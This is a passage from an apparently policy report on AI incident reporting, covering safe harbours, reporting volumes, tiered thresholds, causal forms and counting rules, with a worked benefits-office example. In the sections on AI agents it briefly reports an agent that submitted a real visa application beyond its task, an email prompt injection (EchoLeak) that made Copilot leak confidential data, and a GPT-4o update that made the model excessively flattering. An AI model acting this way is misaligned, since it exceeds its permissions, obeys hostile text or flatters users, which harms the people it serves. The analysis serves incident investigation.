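These doubts apply mostly to voluntary participation by companies. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), EU aviation rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting with the removal of names and a "just culture", which means punishing gross negligence but not honest mistakes. A legislature can therefore require an organisation to report and still protect the employee who speaks up.

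### Safe harbours and negligence

Several proposals would extend protection to AI companies themselves through a safe harbour, which spares a company some or all of the legal consequences if it reports under set conditions. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours for candid, early reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection, or "good faith" credits with the regulator, for companies that disclose near misses. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith.

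The obvious objection to safe harbours is that they protect negligence, since a company could skip a basic check, harm somebody, file a report and avoid the consequences. This objection is strong against any protection from victims' lawsuits. If the 190 households could no longer sue the benefits office because it had filed a report, they would lose their remedy so that the regulator could get information. The objection is weaker against a scheme like the FAA's, which waives only the agency's own penalties and excludes accidents.

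*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a conditional version, based on existing regimes for companies that discover violations through systematic audits. Companies that promptly disclose and correct the violations can receive lower penalties or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. An office that tested its caseworkers with planted errors, found that they caught 5%, and reduced their caseload could benefit. Such a rule could not have excused the death in Tempe, but Uber might have used it to report its operators' phone violations beforehand. OpenAI would have missed a 10-day deadline for the Medicare breach, because it waited about 29 days after its security team documented the breach.

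The protection also has to be large enough to affect whether a company reports. Suppose a company faces a €100,000 fine for poor supervision and thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught if it keeps quiet. Keeping quiet then costs it €10,000 on average. If reporting halves the fine, the company pays €50,000 when it reports, which is five times as much. Reporting would be cheaper only if it cut the fine by more than 90%.

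Two changes could make a smaller discount sufficient. A separate €400,000 fine for failing to report would raise the average cost of silence to €50,000, because the office would risk €500,000 in total. Any discount above 50% would then make reporting cheaper. The authority could also improve detection through complaints and audits. If the chance of discovery rose to 50%, silence would cost €50,000 on average even without the extra fine. Real managers also care about their reputations and the people they serve, but where few failures are discovered, a small discount probably won't achieve much.

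Safe harbours work best alongside a public channel and occasional audits. Without that channel and those audits, the authority has to choose between a penalty reduction that looks like an amnesty and one that few companies will use.

### How many reports arrive, and how many don't

A trusted reporting system can attract many reports. NASA's aviation reporting system averaged about 400 a month in its early days. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives totals of 90,100 for 2014 and 106,087 for 2023, with a dip to 65,656 in 2020. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, NASA expected up to 126,000 reports a year, including 107,100 forwarded by airlines from their own reporting systems. NASA estimates that each report takes half an hour to write. It spends about $3 million a year on processing, or roughly $24 per report.

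NASA has two analysts screen each report within five working days (an older edition of the briefing gives three). They group reports of the same event, then choose which ones to analyse fully. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* calls this choice subjective. In February 2026 the system received 8,846 reports and issued 36 safety alerts, or one for every 246 reports.

The American medical-device database is far larger. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. Medtech Insight's *FDA Awash In Adverse Events* (2018) gives the 2017 total as 1,459,928.

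Everhart and colleagues examined about 4.4 million initial reports that manufacturers filed between September 2019 and December 2022. According to Physician's Weekly, 13,587 of them (about 0.3%) concerned deaths, about 1.55 million concerned injuries and about 2.87 million concerned malfunctions. Manufacturers filed 71.0% of the reports within the required 30 days. Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late* states that 13.6% were late and the rest had missing or invalid dates. About 9.1% of all reports, some 400,000, arrived after more than 180 days. A small number of manufacturers sent most of the late reports, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025).

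The reports are also concentrated on a few products. In a commercial guide, Ran Chen (2026) calculates that glucose monitors and insulin pumps accounted for more than half of 14.4 million reports from 2020 to 2025, largely because a few manufacturers file so many.

Despite its size, the database probably misses many events. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health workers and found that about 45% had encountered an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The results varied widely between surveys, so the gap is a rough estimate. Hospitals' own incident systems also miss events. CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry* cites a 2012 federal report which estimated, from a sample of Medicare patients, that these systems had captured only 14% of the adverse events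 patients suffered in hospital.

Reports about medical software are rare. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 reports about software sold as a medical device from 2015 to 2019, compared with 5.1 million for all devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for 5.2% of the AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, a lower rate than for other devices.

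AI devices may be safer, since many only assist a doctor. But if software misses a tumour and the doctor agrees with it, the miss may look like an ordinary diagnostic error, and nobody thinks of filing a device report. The FDA warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE)* that the database cannot show how often adverse events occur. An editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) calls for active surveillance using data from routine health care. A benefits office could do the equivalent by rechecking a sample of decisions without waiting for a complaint.

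Nobody has a comparable estimate for developers of the most capable AI models. Besides the unreported RubyGems incident, Bastians and Herbosch point to the Australian breach. OpenAI has not said whether it reported that breach to the AI Office.

### When reports outrun readers

Suppose an authority supervises 400 deployers and has five analysts who each work 1,600 hours a year, for a total of 8,000 hours. Sorting a report takes them half an hour, and a full analysis takes another six hours.

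With a high threshold, deployers report only grave harm and narrowly averted deaths or serious injuries, and the authority analyses all 600 reports it receives a year. With a low threshold, they report any harm or near miss, and the authority receives 60,000 reports a year, including the same 600. It sorts them all, then analyses those 600 and 600 others that look informative.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
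|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | 600 | 60,000 |
| Hours of sorting | 300 | 30,000 |
| Hours of full analysis | 3,600 | 7,200 |
| Total hours | 3,900 | 37,200 |
| Analysts needed | 2.4 | 23.3 |

At the low threshold, the five analysts could sort only 16,000 reports in a year, even if they did nothing else. If the grave cases arrived at random among the others, the analysts would see about 160 of the 600 and have no time to analyse any of them. The authority would then know less about the worst incidents than if it had set a higher threshold.

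These figures assume that people do the sorting. A language model could read 60,000 reports quickly, and if analysts checked only one in ten, sorting would take them 3,000 hours. Adding 7,200 hours of analysis brings the total to 10,200, which is still too much for five people, but no longer by an absurd margin. Some public commenters on NASA's system suggested this use of AI, while another warned that automated processing would harm safety unless it guaranteed anonymity. The authority would also need to test the model with planted reports, because analysts can rely too much on a sorting tool, just as caseworkers can on a fraud tool.

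AI helps the people who file reports less than it helps the people who read them, because somebody still has to notice each minor event and find out what happened. A low reporting threshold would probably lead many deployers to send vague, near-identical reports, which would be of little use even if a machine could read them easily.

### Reporting in tiers

The authority doesn't have to handle every event in the same way. It can require fast, individual reports of grave events, collect minor ones as periodic totals, and leave most near misses to a voluntary channel. With the same five analysts, it might look like this:

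| Tier | Who reports, and when | Yearly volume | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave harm, or a narrowly averted death or serious injury | Deployer and developer, within days | 600 reports | 3,900 |
| Minor harm and corrected errors | Deployer, as a quarterly total | 1,600 totals | 800 |
| Other near misses and weaknesses | Anyone, voluntarily | 4,000 reports, 200 of them analysed fully | 3,200 |

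The total is 7,900 hours, just within the authority's 8,000. Deployers still have to count minor events, but they avoid writing tens of thousands of separate reports about them. This answers most of the objection that reporting is too burdensome without limiting the duty to malfunctions, because the tiers sort events by harm rather than by whether a machine or a person was at fault.

Deadlines can vary within the top tier. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests a range from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Wei and Heim favour accepting an incomplete first notice, as the EU does, so the authority can respond before anyone knows the cause. Protection can also vary. Voluntary reports could be confidential and carry a waiver of penalties similar to the FAA's, while a company that caused grave harm would get at most a lower fine for prompt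 disclosure.

The middle tier is the weak point because a total can hide a serious pattern. From 1999 to April 2019, the FDA ran a programme that let manufacturers send some device reports as summaries, which it later published. WCNC, an American television station, quotes a critic who said surgeons might have considered other options if they had known that breast implants had 450,000 more adverse events than they thought. An authority that accepts totals should therefore publish them promptly and ask for individual files when a number rises sharply.

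Small harms can also add up to a serious one. One household's lost payment might belong in the quarterly total, but 190 in a year probably call for a full report. The authority could set a limit on wrongly stopped payments, above which the office would have to send one. The limit would have to apply to estimated as well as proven mistakes, since few households appeal. If a quarterly audit of confirmed claims, like the one described earlier, produced an estimate of about 48 wrongly stopped payments, the office should report that number even if only two households had complained.

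## How to record causes and count incidents

The benefits office has to fill in a form to report its 190 wrongly stopped payments. If the form's only question about causes is what went wrong with the software, the person filling it in will have little to write, because the tool performed as documented. The authority then has to decide whether to count one incident or 190 in its statistics.

### The OECD's form and its causal links

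Perset and colleagues list seven compulsory entries in the OECD's template: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the system's name and the names of its developer and deployer are optional, so a report can be complete without identifying the system. That makes sense for a form open to anyone, since members of the public may not know which system an organisation uses. An authority that takes reports from deployers should make those entries compulsory, and the OECD allows such changes.

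The reporter chooses one or more of six categories in Annex C to describe the link between the system and the incident, and can add her own. The OECD calls the first three categories direct and the other three indirect. Two of the indirect categories have subdivisions, shown here in separate rows.

| Category | What it covers | The OECD's example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | A malfunction or wrong output is the main reason for the incident | A self-driving car misreads road signals and crashes |
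| Contributing factor | The system plays a secondary role | Traffic software adds to congestion during an emergency response |
| Failure to act | The system misses something it should have handled | Fraud detection software overlooks suspicious transactions |
| Overreliance and intentional misuse: overreliance | A user depends too much on the system and neglects oversight | A physician accepts a wrong treatment that a diagnosis tool suggested |
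| Overreliance and intentional misuse: misuse | Somebody uses a working system to do harm | Somebody uses a security system's facial recognition to watch people without their consent |
| Human error: developer | People make mistakes while building the system | A data scientist trains a model on flawed data |
| Human error: operator | Lack of skill, wrong configuration, inadequate monitoring or unsuitable use | An operator misreads a recommendation and acts wrongly |
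| Human error: user | Misunderstood outputs, bad inputs or lack of training | A driver stops an autonomous vehicle from changing lanes after it has detected a collision |
| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | The system works as intended but breaks the law | A system violates data protection rules |

The annex covers far more human conduct than a malfunction test would, but its category "overreliance and intentional misuse" combines very different problems. It includes both a physician who trusts a tool too much and somebody who secretly watches people. An authority that counted reports in this category would learn little about either problem. CSET's *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"* separates them, listing misuse among the intentional mechanisms of harm and human-in-the-loop problems among the unintentional ones.

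The driver in the table ignored a system that was right. This is underreliance, but the OECD classifies it as user error. An oversight lapse would normally count as operator error because that category includes "inadequate monitoring", though the phrase fits a person who looked away better than an office that assigned too few people. Withheld information has no category of its own unless withholding it broke the law. A reporter can select "transparency" in a separate list of principles, but this doesn't show whether missing information helped cause the harm.

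### The Commission's form and two alternatives

The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has one text box for what went wrong with the system, the effects and the likely causality, and a later one for the developer's evaluation of "possible root causes /causative factors". It has no entries for supervision, reliance or what people had been told. Its boxes for serial, batch and firmware numbers suit physical devices, such as infusion pumps, better than software such as fraud-detection tools.

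The form requires an estimate of the number of users affected, which would be misleading for the benefits office. The tool's users are the caseworkers, and none of them lost a payment, so a reporter who read the entry literally could enter zero. The developer must also provide the causal analysis even when a deployer submits the form, so the developer would have to explain what happened in somebody else's office.

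The form usefully has separate entries for the dates of the incident, its detection and the moment the company knew it was reportable, so slow detection would be visible. It also lets a company close a case later as non-reportable, and submitting it is not a conclusion that the system failed. But the draft form contains none of the causal categories in the OECD's annex, even though the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) says the EU seeks alignment with the OECD's framework.

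Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose recording technical factors separately from other contributing factors. Technical factors include system failures and model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. Other factors include weak governance, user misuse and intentional abuse. Dixon and Frase also want reports to describe existing safeguards and policies. The benefits office could state there how it reviewed flags.

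Sidhu and colleagues provide a fuller template. The reporter first describes what the system did, without explaining why, and then selects suspected contributing factors from a list that includes user behaviour, organisational context and governance gaps. The reporter also marks dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and enters affected users and non-users separately, so the 190 households would appear in the report. However, the template defines the end of an incident as the date when the system returned to normal functioning, which doesn't work for the fraud tool because it functioned normally throughout.

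| Form | Supervision | Information given | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | "Inadequate monitoring" under operator error | Only as a principle or a breach of law | Overreliance, grouped with misuse |
| Commission's draft | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Dixon and Frase | Existing safeguards; weak governance | Technical documents such as system cards | Only under "other factors" |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Organisational context; safety measures | Known limitations, but not who knew them | User behaviour |

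None of the four forms has a clear entry for what people had been told, so an authority would have to add one. The authority could ask which of the system's limits the developer had disclosed, whether staff had received this information, and whether the affected people knew that AI was involved. For supervision, the most useful entries would be who had to check the output, how much time they had, and how many errors they stopped. For reliance, the reporter could state whether a person accepted a wrong output or rejected a correct one, and what evidence they had at the time.

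A form with more boxes takes longer to fill in, and a tired reporter may write "not applicable" in all of them. Sidhu and colleagues would therefore ask for suspected causes in the first report and leave detailed analysis to later ones. A deployer could probably answer the questions about staffing and letters within a few days, because the answers are in its own files.

### Four levels of human failure

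*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which the aviation industry uses to classify the causes of accidents, including causes beyond the pilot's own mistakes. HFACS has four levels. The level closest to the accident is the unsafe act, such as a slip in a practised skill. The other three, in order of distance from the accident, are the preconditions that made the act more likely, unsafe supervision, and the influence of the organisation.

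The scheme also fits the Tempe crash and the benefits office fairly well. This is one possible classification:

| HFACS level | Tempe crash | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational influences | Uber assesses risks inadequately and removes the second operator | The office assigns too few hours to reviewing flags |
| Unsafe supervision | Supervisors rarely check the camera footage | Managers never compare overrides with expected errors |
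| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The operator has become complacent on a familiar route | Caseworkers are short of time, and most flags are correct |
| Unsafe acts | The operator watches a show on her phone | A caseworker confirms a wrong flag |

Two careful people could classify some of these differently. HFACS counts "planned inappropriate operations" as unsafe supervision, and the removal of Uber's second operator could go there. This matters little for a single investigation, which would describe the decision anyway, but it can distort statistics, because a rise in "unsafe supervision" could come from how a new analyst classifies incidents.

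A bigger limitation of HFACS for AI is that it was designed to explain what people do. It has no obvious category for Uber's software repeatedly reclassifying the woman and discarding her earlier positions. An investigator could call the software a precondition for the operator's failure, but that wouldn't explain why the software behaved as it did.

### Three kinds of factors for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues adapt the human-factors approach to AI agents. They divide causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors:

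- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from a particular use. The task may be vague, a tool may be broken or too powerful, or the information may be false or contain an attacker's instructions.
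- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues use the term to classify visible behaviour and don't assume that an agent has a human-like mind.

Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors. In Anthropic's visa incident, for example, the practice form's failure to load and the agent's access to the live website were contextual factors. The agent treated a real application as an acceptable substitute, which looks like a cognitive error in decision-making. Training that rewarded the model for finishing tasks regardless of the consequences could have been a system factor, though that is only a guess.

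To test such a guess, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and details of its tools. Outsiders can establish little without these, as Ezell and colleagues show with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise that the instructions were untrustworthy, or recognised this and complied anyway. The two failures would probably need different fixes.

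The logs may contain private messages, so Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted versions in the report and keeping complete ones for investigators. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anybody notices an attack that built up gradually. Even logs kept long enough may not show what caused an incident, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

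Ezell and colleagues' scheme has no category for the people at Anthropic who should have noticed the May applications before the August ones. HFACS covers the people around the agent but not the agent itself, so an authority could use both schemes.

### Why a single root cause blames the last person

If a form has room for only one root cause, the reporter in the benefits office would probably write "caseworker error". The caseworker's click came just before the harm, the log contains her name, and she may have broken a written rule to check every file. The managers' staffing decision came months earlier and may have broken no rule. To connect that decision to a particular household, somebody would have to reconstruct how long each review took.

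The person filling in the form may also prefer to write "caseworker error", because then a manager doesn't have to explain the staffing and a developer doesn't have to explain the tool.

In the Tempe case, the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also recorded Uber's contribution. A database that kept only the probable cause would show that the operator was looking at her phone, but not that emergency braking was disabled or that Uber rarely checked the camera footage of its operators. A company can change those practices more reliably than human attention.

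Recording only one cause for an incident is often inaccurate as well as unfair. Suppose the benefits office could buy a better tool, with one wrong flag in 50, give caseworkers enough time to catch half of the wrong flags, or do both.

| Change | Wrong flags | Caught by caseworkers | Households losing payments | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 10 | 190 | – |
| Better tool | 40 | 2 | 38 | 152 (80%) |
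| More review time | 200 | 100 | 100 | 90 (47%) |
| Both | 40 | 20 | 20 | 170 (89%) |

The better tool alone would prevent 80% of the losses and more review time alone would prevent 47%. These add up to more than 100% because many of the losses needed both a wrong flag and a hurried review, so removing either would have prevented them. There is no correct way to divide the 190 losses between the tool and the workload, or to assign them all to one.

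Software failures can also have several causes that act together. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that a combination of changes had caused this, although each had looked beneficial by itself.

Almost every workplace is short of time and almost every incident has some "organisational context", so a list of contributing factors can end up with everything ticked. The authority then learns no more than it would from a single cause. Each factor should therefore come with a piece of evidence and a note on whether it is known or only suspected. A report can list several factors without excusing anyone's wrongdoing, such as that of an operator who watches television while supervising a car.

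### How many incidents involve overreliance

Public databases already contain thousands of reports, so researchers can try to classify causes after the event. Ibrahim and colleagues did this for overreliance, using 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database. They gave each entry's title and description to three language models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with identical instructions. They counted an entry as overreliance only if all three models classified it that way, which happened for 147 entries (11%).

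The instructions defined overreliance as trusting an AI system too much without adequate verification or oversight. They included cases where people followed recommendations uncritically, became inattentive, or left a decision that needed human judgment entirely to AI. They excluded purely technical errors, privacy violations, deepfake scams, and biased outputs that nobody had failed to check. The definition also covers harm caused by a lack of human supervision, so some of the 147 are probably oversight lapses in which no individual trusted the system too much. The exercise did not cover underreliance.

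To check the labels, one of the researchers classified 100 entries without seeing the models' answers and agreed with the models on 78. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.528, where 1 is perfect. The researchers call this moderate. The researcher agreed with 70% of the entries the models labeled as overreliance (precision), and the models found 70% of the cases the researcher considered overreliance (recall).

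The recall figure overstates the share of overreliance cases the models found in the database, because positive labels were much more common in the sample. The published rates imply that the models had labelled 37 of the 100 sampled entries as overreliance and 63 as something else. The researcher disagreed with 11 labels in each group. If the same error rates held for the whole database, about 103 of the 147 positive labels would be right, but the models would have missed about 208 cases among the other 1,192 entries. Overreliance would then account for about 311 entries, or 23% of the database instead of 11%.

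That estimate is rough because it depends on one person's judgment and because the paper describes the sample as half positive and half negative, which doesn't match its published rates. But it shows that requiring unanimity probably made the count too low. That makes unanimity a poor rule for estimating how common overreliance is, though it is reasonable for finding clear examples.

Ibrahim and colleagues also plotted the yearly number of overreliance incidents and their share of all incidents from 2015 to 2025. They report that the number grew as AI spread, while the share was sustained. They consider the labels good enough to describe trends, but not to test whether the rate changed at a particular time.

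### What press reports leave out

The AI Incident Database relies mainly on public material, such as news stories and legal claims. The OECD's monitor finds incidents in reputable news outlets, which it selects by web traffic. Both therefore depend on somebody noticing the harm, connecting it to AI and persuading a journalist that it matters. They would miss the benefits office case because the households don't know about the tool and so can't connect the harm to AI.

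Journalists also have little access to the evidence that distinguishes one human failure from another. They may learn that a doctor followed bad advice, but not that she had 90 seconds per patient or that the developer had overstated the tool's accuracy. Wrong outputs that staff corrected rarely make the news. If a story leaves out the human reviewer, a model given only a title and a description has no basis for labeling the incident as overreliance.

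In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) write that some uncertainty is unavoidable even when reporting is mandatory. To establish a cause, an investigator has to judge what would have happened if the AI system had behaved differently, and sometimes nobody can know. They also describe a scheme in which annotators record the technical causes of a failure and mark each as "known" or "potential". When they wrote, annotators had applied it to 188 of more than 750 incidents. The scheme doesn't fit incidents without a technical failing, so it leaves out many of the disputed cases.

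Press data can still show that a kind of failure exists. A single well-documented wrongful arrest is enough to make a police force check its procedures. But press data is much weaker evidence that one kind of failure is more common than another.

### Why a count is not a rate

Suppose a database records 10 overreliance cases among 100 incidents in one year and 20 among 200 the next, when people use AI three times as much. The count has doubled, the share is still 10%, and the number of cases per use has fallen by a third, so a newspaper could accurately report that overreliance was rising, stable or falling, depending on the measure it used. Press attention may also have changed, which would affect the count even if people behaved the same way.

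An incident rate needs a measure of use, and several are possible. If the benefits office processes 40,000 claims a year, the 190 lost payments are about 0.5% of all claims, 9.5% of flagged claims and 95% of wrong flags. The first percentage describes the risk to an average claimant, and a manager who wanted to defend the office would quote it accurately. The second describes the risk to somebody the tool has flagged. Only the third measures how well caseworkers catch the tool's errors.

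Dixon and Frase's components include the size of the exposed population and the frequency of the harm, which would help an authority calculate rates. The OECD's form has only broad categories for the scale of deployment, from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. Deployers of high-risk systems could fairly easily state how many outputs the system produced in the period and how many people those outputs concerned. Measuring use is harder for a general chatbot, because conversations about recipes are of little use for estimating the risk of bad medical advice.

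### One incident, 190 or 200

Paeth and colleagues describe the counting problem in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for every family. The dates are also hard to set, because it is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm to families whose children went into foster care continued after the accusations stopped.

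The choice can reverse a trend. Suppose that in its second year the benefits office gives caseworkers more time, and they catch 100 of the year's 200 wrong flags. The office also starts mentioning the tool in its letters, so the share of wronged households that appeal rises from 10% to 30%, and every appeal succeeds.

| What counts as one incident | First year | Second year | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
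| The whole event at one office | 1 | 1 | None |
| A household that wrongly lost its payment | 190 | 100 | Down 47% |
| A wrong flag, including near misses | 200 | 200 | None |
| A successful appeal | 19 | 30 | Up 58% |

The office improved considerably, but only the count of harmed households shows it. Counting the whole event as one incident hides the improvement. Adding near misses to harm also hides it, because each household that caseworkers rescue moves from harm to near miss and the total stays the same. Counting appeals penalises the office for its openness.

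Counting rules also determine whether an event reaches a threshold. Suppose an authority requires a full report when an incident causes more than 50 households to lose their payments. If the office counts the year as one incident, with 190 households affected, it must file a full report. If it counts each household as a separate incident, none of the 190 incidents requires one. It could also avoid a full report by counting each quarter as an incident, with 47 or 48 households in each. The same problem can arise with much graver harm, since California's two alternative thresholds for catastrophic risk, one for deaths and serious injuries and one for property damage, both apply to a single incident.

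The authority therefore needs a rule for combining cases. It could add up harms over any 12 months and treat them as one incident if they involve the same system and suspected causes. The AI Incident Database similarly calls an event a "variant" if it shares its causes, systems and kind of harm with a known incident. If the same tool caused 30 offices to lose 40 households' payments each, no office would pass the limit of 50, but the total would be 1,200. Only the developer or the authority could see the total, so each report should identify the product and its version.

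The authority may not know at first whether two cases have the same cause, so it should be able to merge or split incidents later. It should keep the original report numbers so that researchers can trace the change. A repaired system that fails again should probably count as a new incident, because the repair may have been inadequate.

For statistics, it is best for the authority to record separate counts: one incident, 190 households harmed, 10 near misses and 2,000 flags. Anyone can then calculate the rate they need. If harm continues into a new year, the authority counts the incident in the year it began and each lost payment in the year it happened.

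### A sample report from the benefits office

Suppose the office rechecks a random 100 of its 1,990 confirmed claims in January and finds that 10 households should have kept their payments. Its first report could look like this:

| Entry | Answer |
|---|---|
| Report | Initial report by the deployer |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December (known) |
| Detected | 20 January, through an audit (known) |
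| System | Fraud-detection tool, with product name and version |
| What the system did | Flagged 2,000 claims, about one in ten wrongly, as its documentation led us to expect |
| What people did | Caseworkers confirmed 1,990 flags, and we stopped those payments |
| Harm | About 190 households wrongly lost payments (estimated) |
| Near misses | Caseworkers overturned 10 wrong flags (known) |
| Action taken | We have stopped acting on new flags and started rechecking confirmed claims |

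The contributing factors would go in a separate table, where none of them has to be the root cause:

| Contributing factor | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | Documented error rate and audit results | Known |
| Too little review time | We assigned 1,600 hours to work that needed 4,000 | Known |
| No check on supervision | Managers did not compare 10 overrides with about 200 expected errors | Known |
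| Overreliance | In 7 of the 10 wrong decisions, the file contained clear evidence against the flag | Known for the sample |
| Interface | Confirming takes one click; overturning requires 300 words | Suspected |
| Letters | They did not mention the tool, which may have discouraged appeals | Suspected |

The developer would add its own part on the tool's accuracy and interface. It might dispute the interface entry, for example by showing that caseworkers in other offices overturn many of the same software's flags. The authority could then ask the office for its review times before deciding which explanation fits better.

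The office is right to mark the 190 as an estimate, because a sample of 100 with 10 errors is compatible with anything from about 100 to 350 wrong decisions among the 1,990. The documented error rate supports a figure near 190, but it may not hold for this office. If the office extended the audit to 400 claims and again found 10% wrong, the range would narrow to roughly 150 to 250, which would be precise enough for the authority's statistics. But to find and repay every affected household, the office would have to recheck the other 1,590 claims, which would take 3,180 hours at two hours each.
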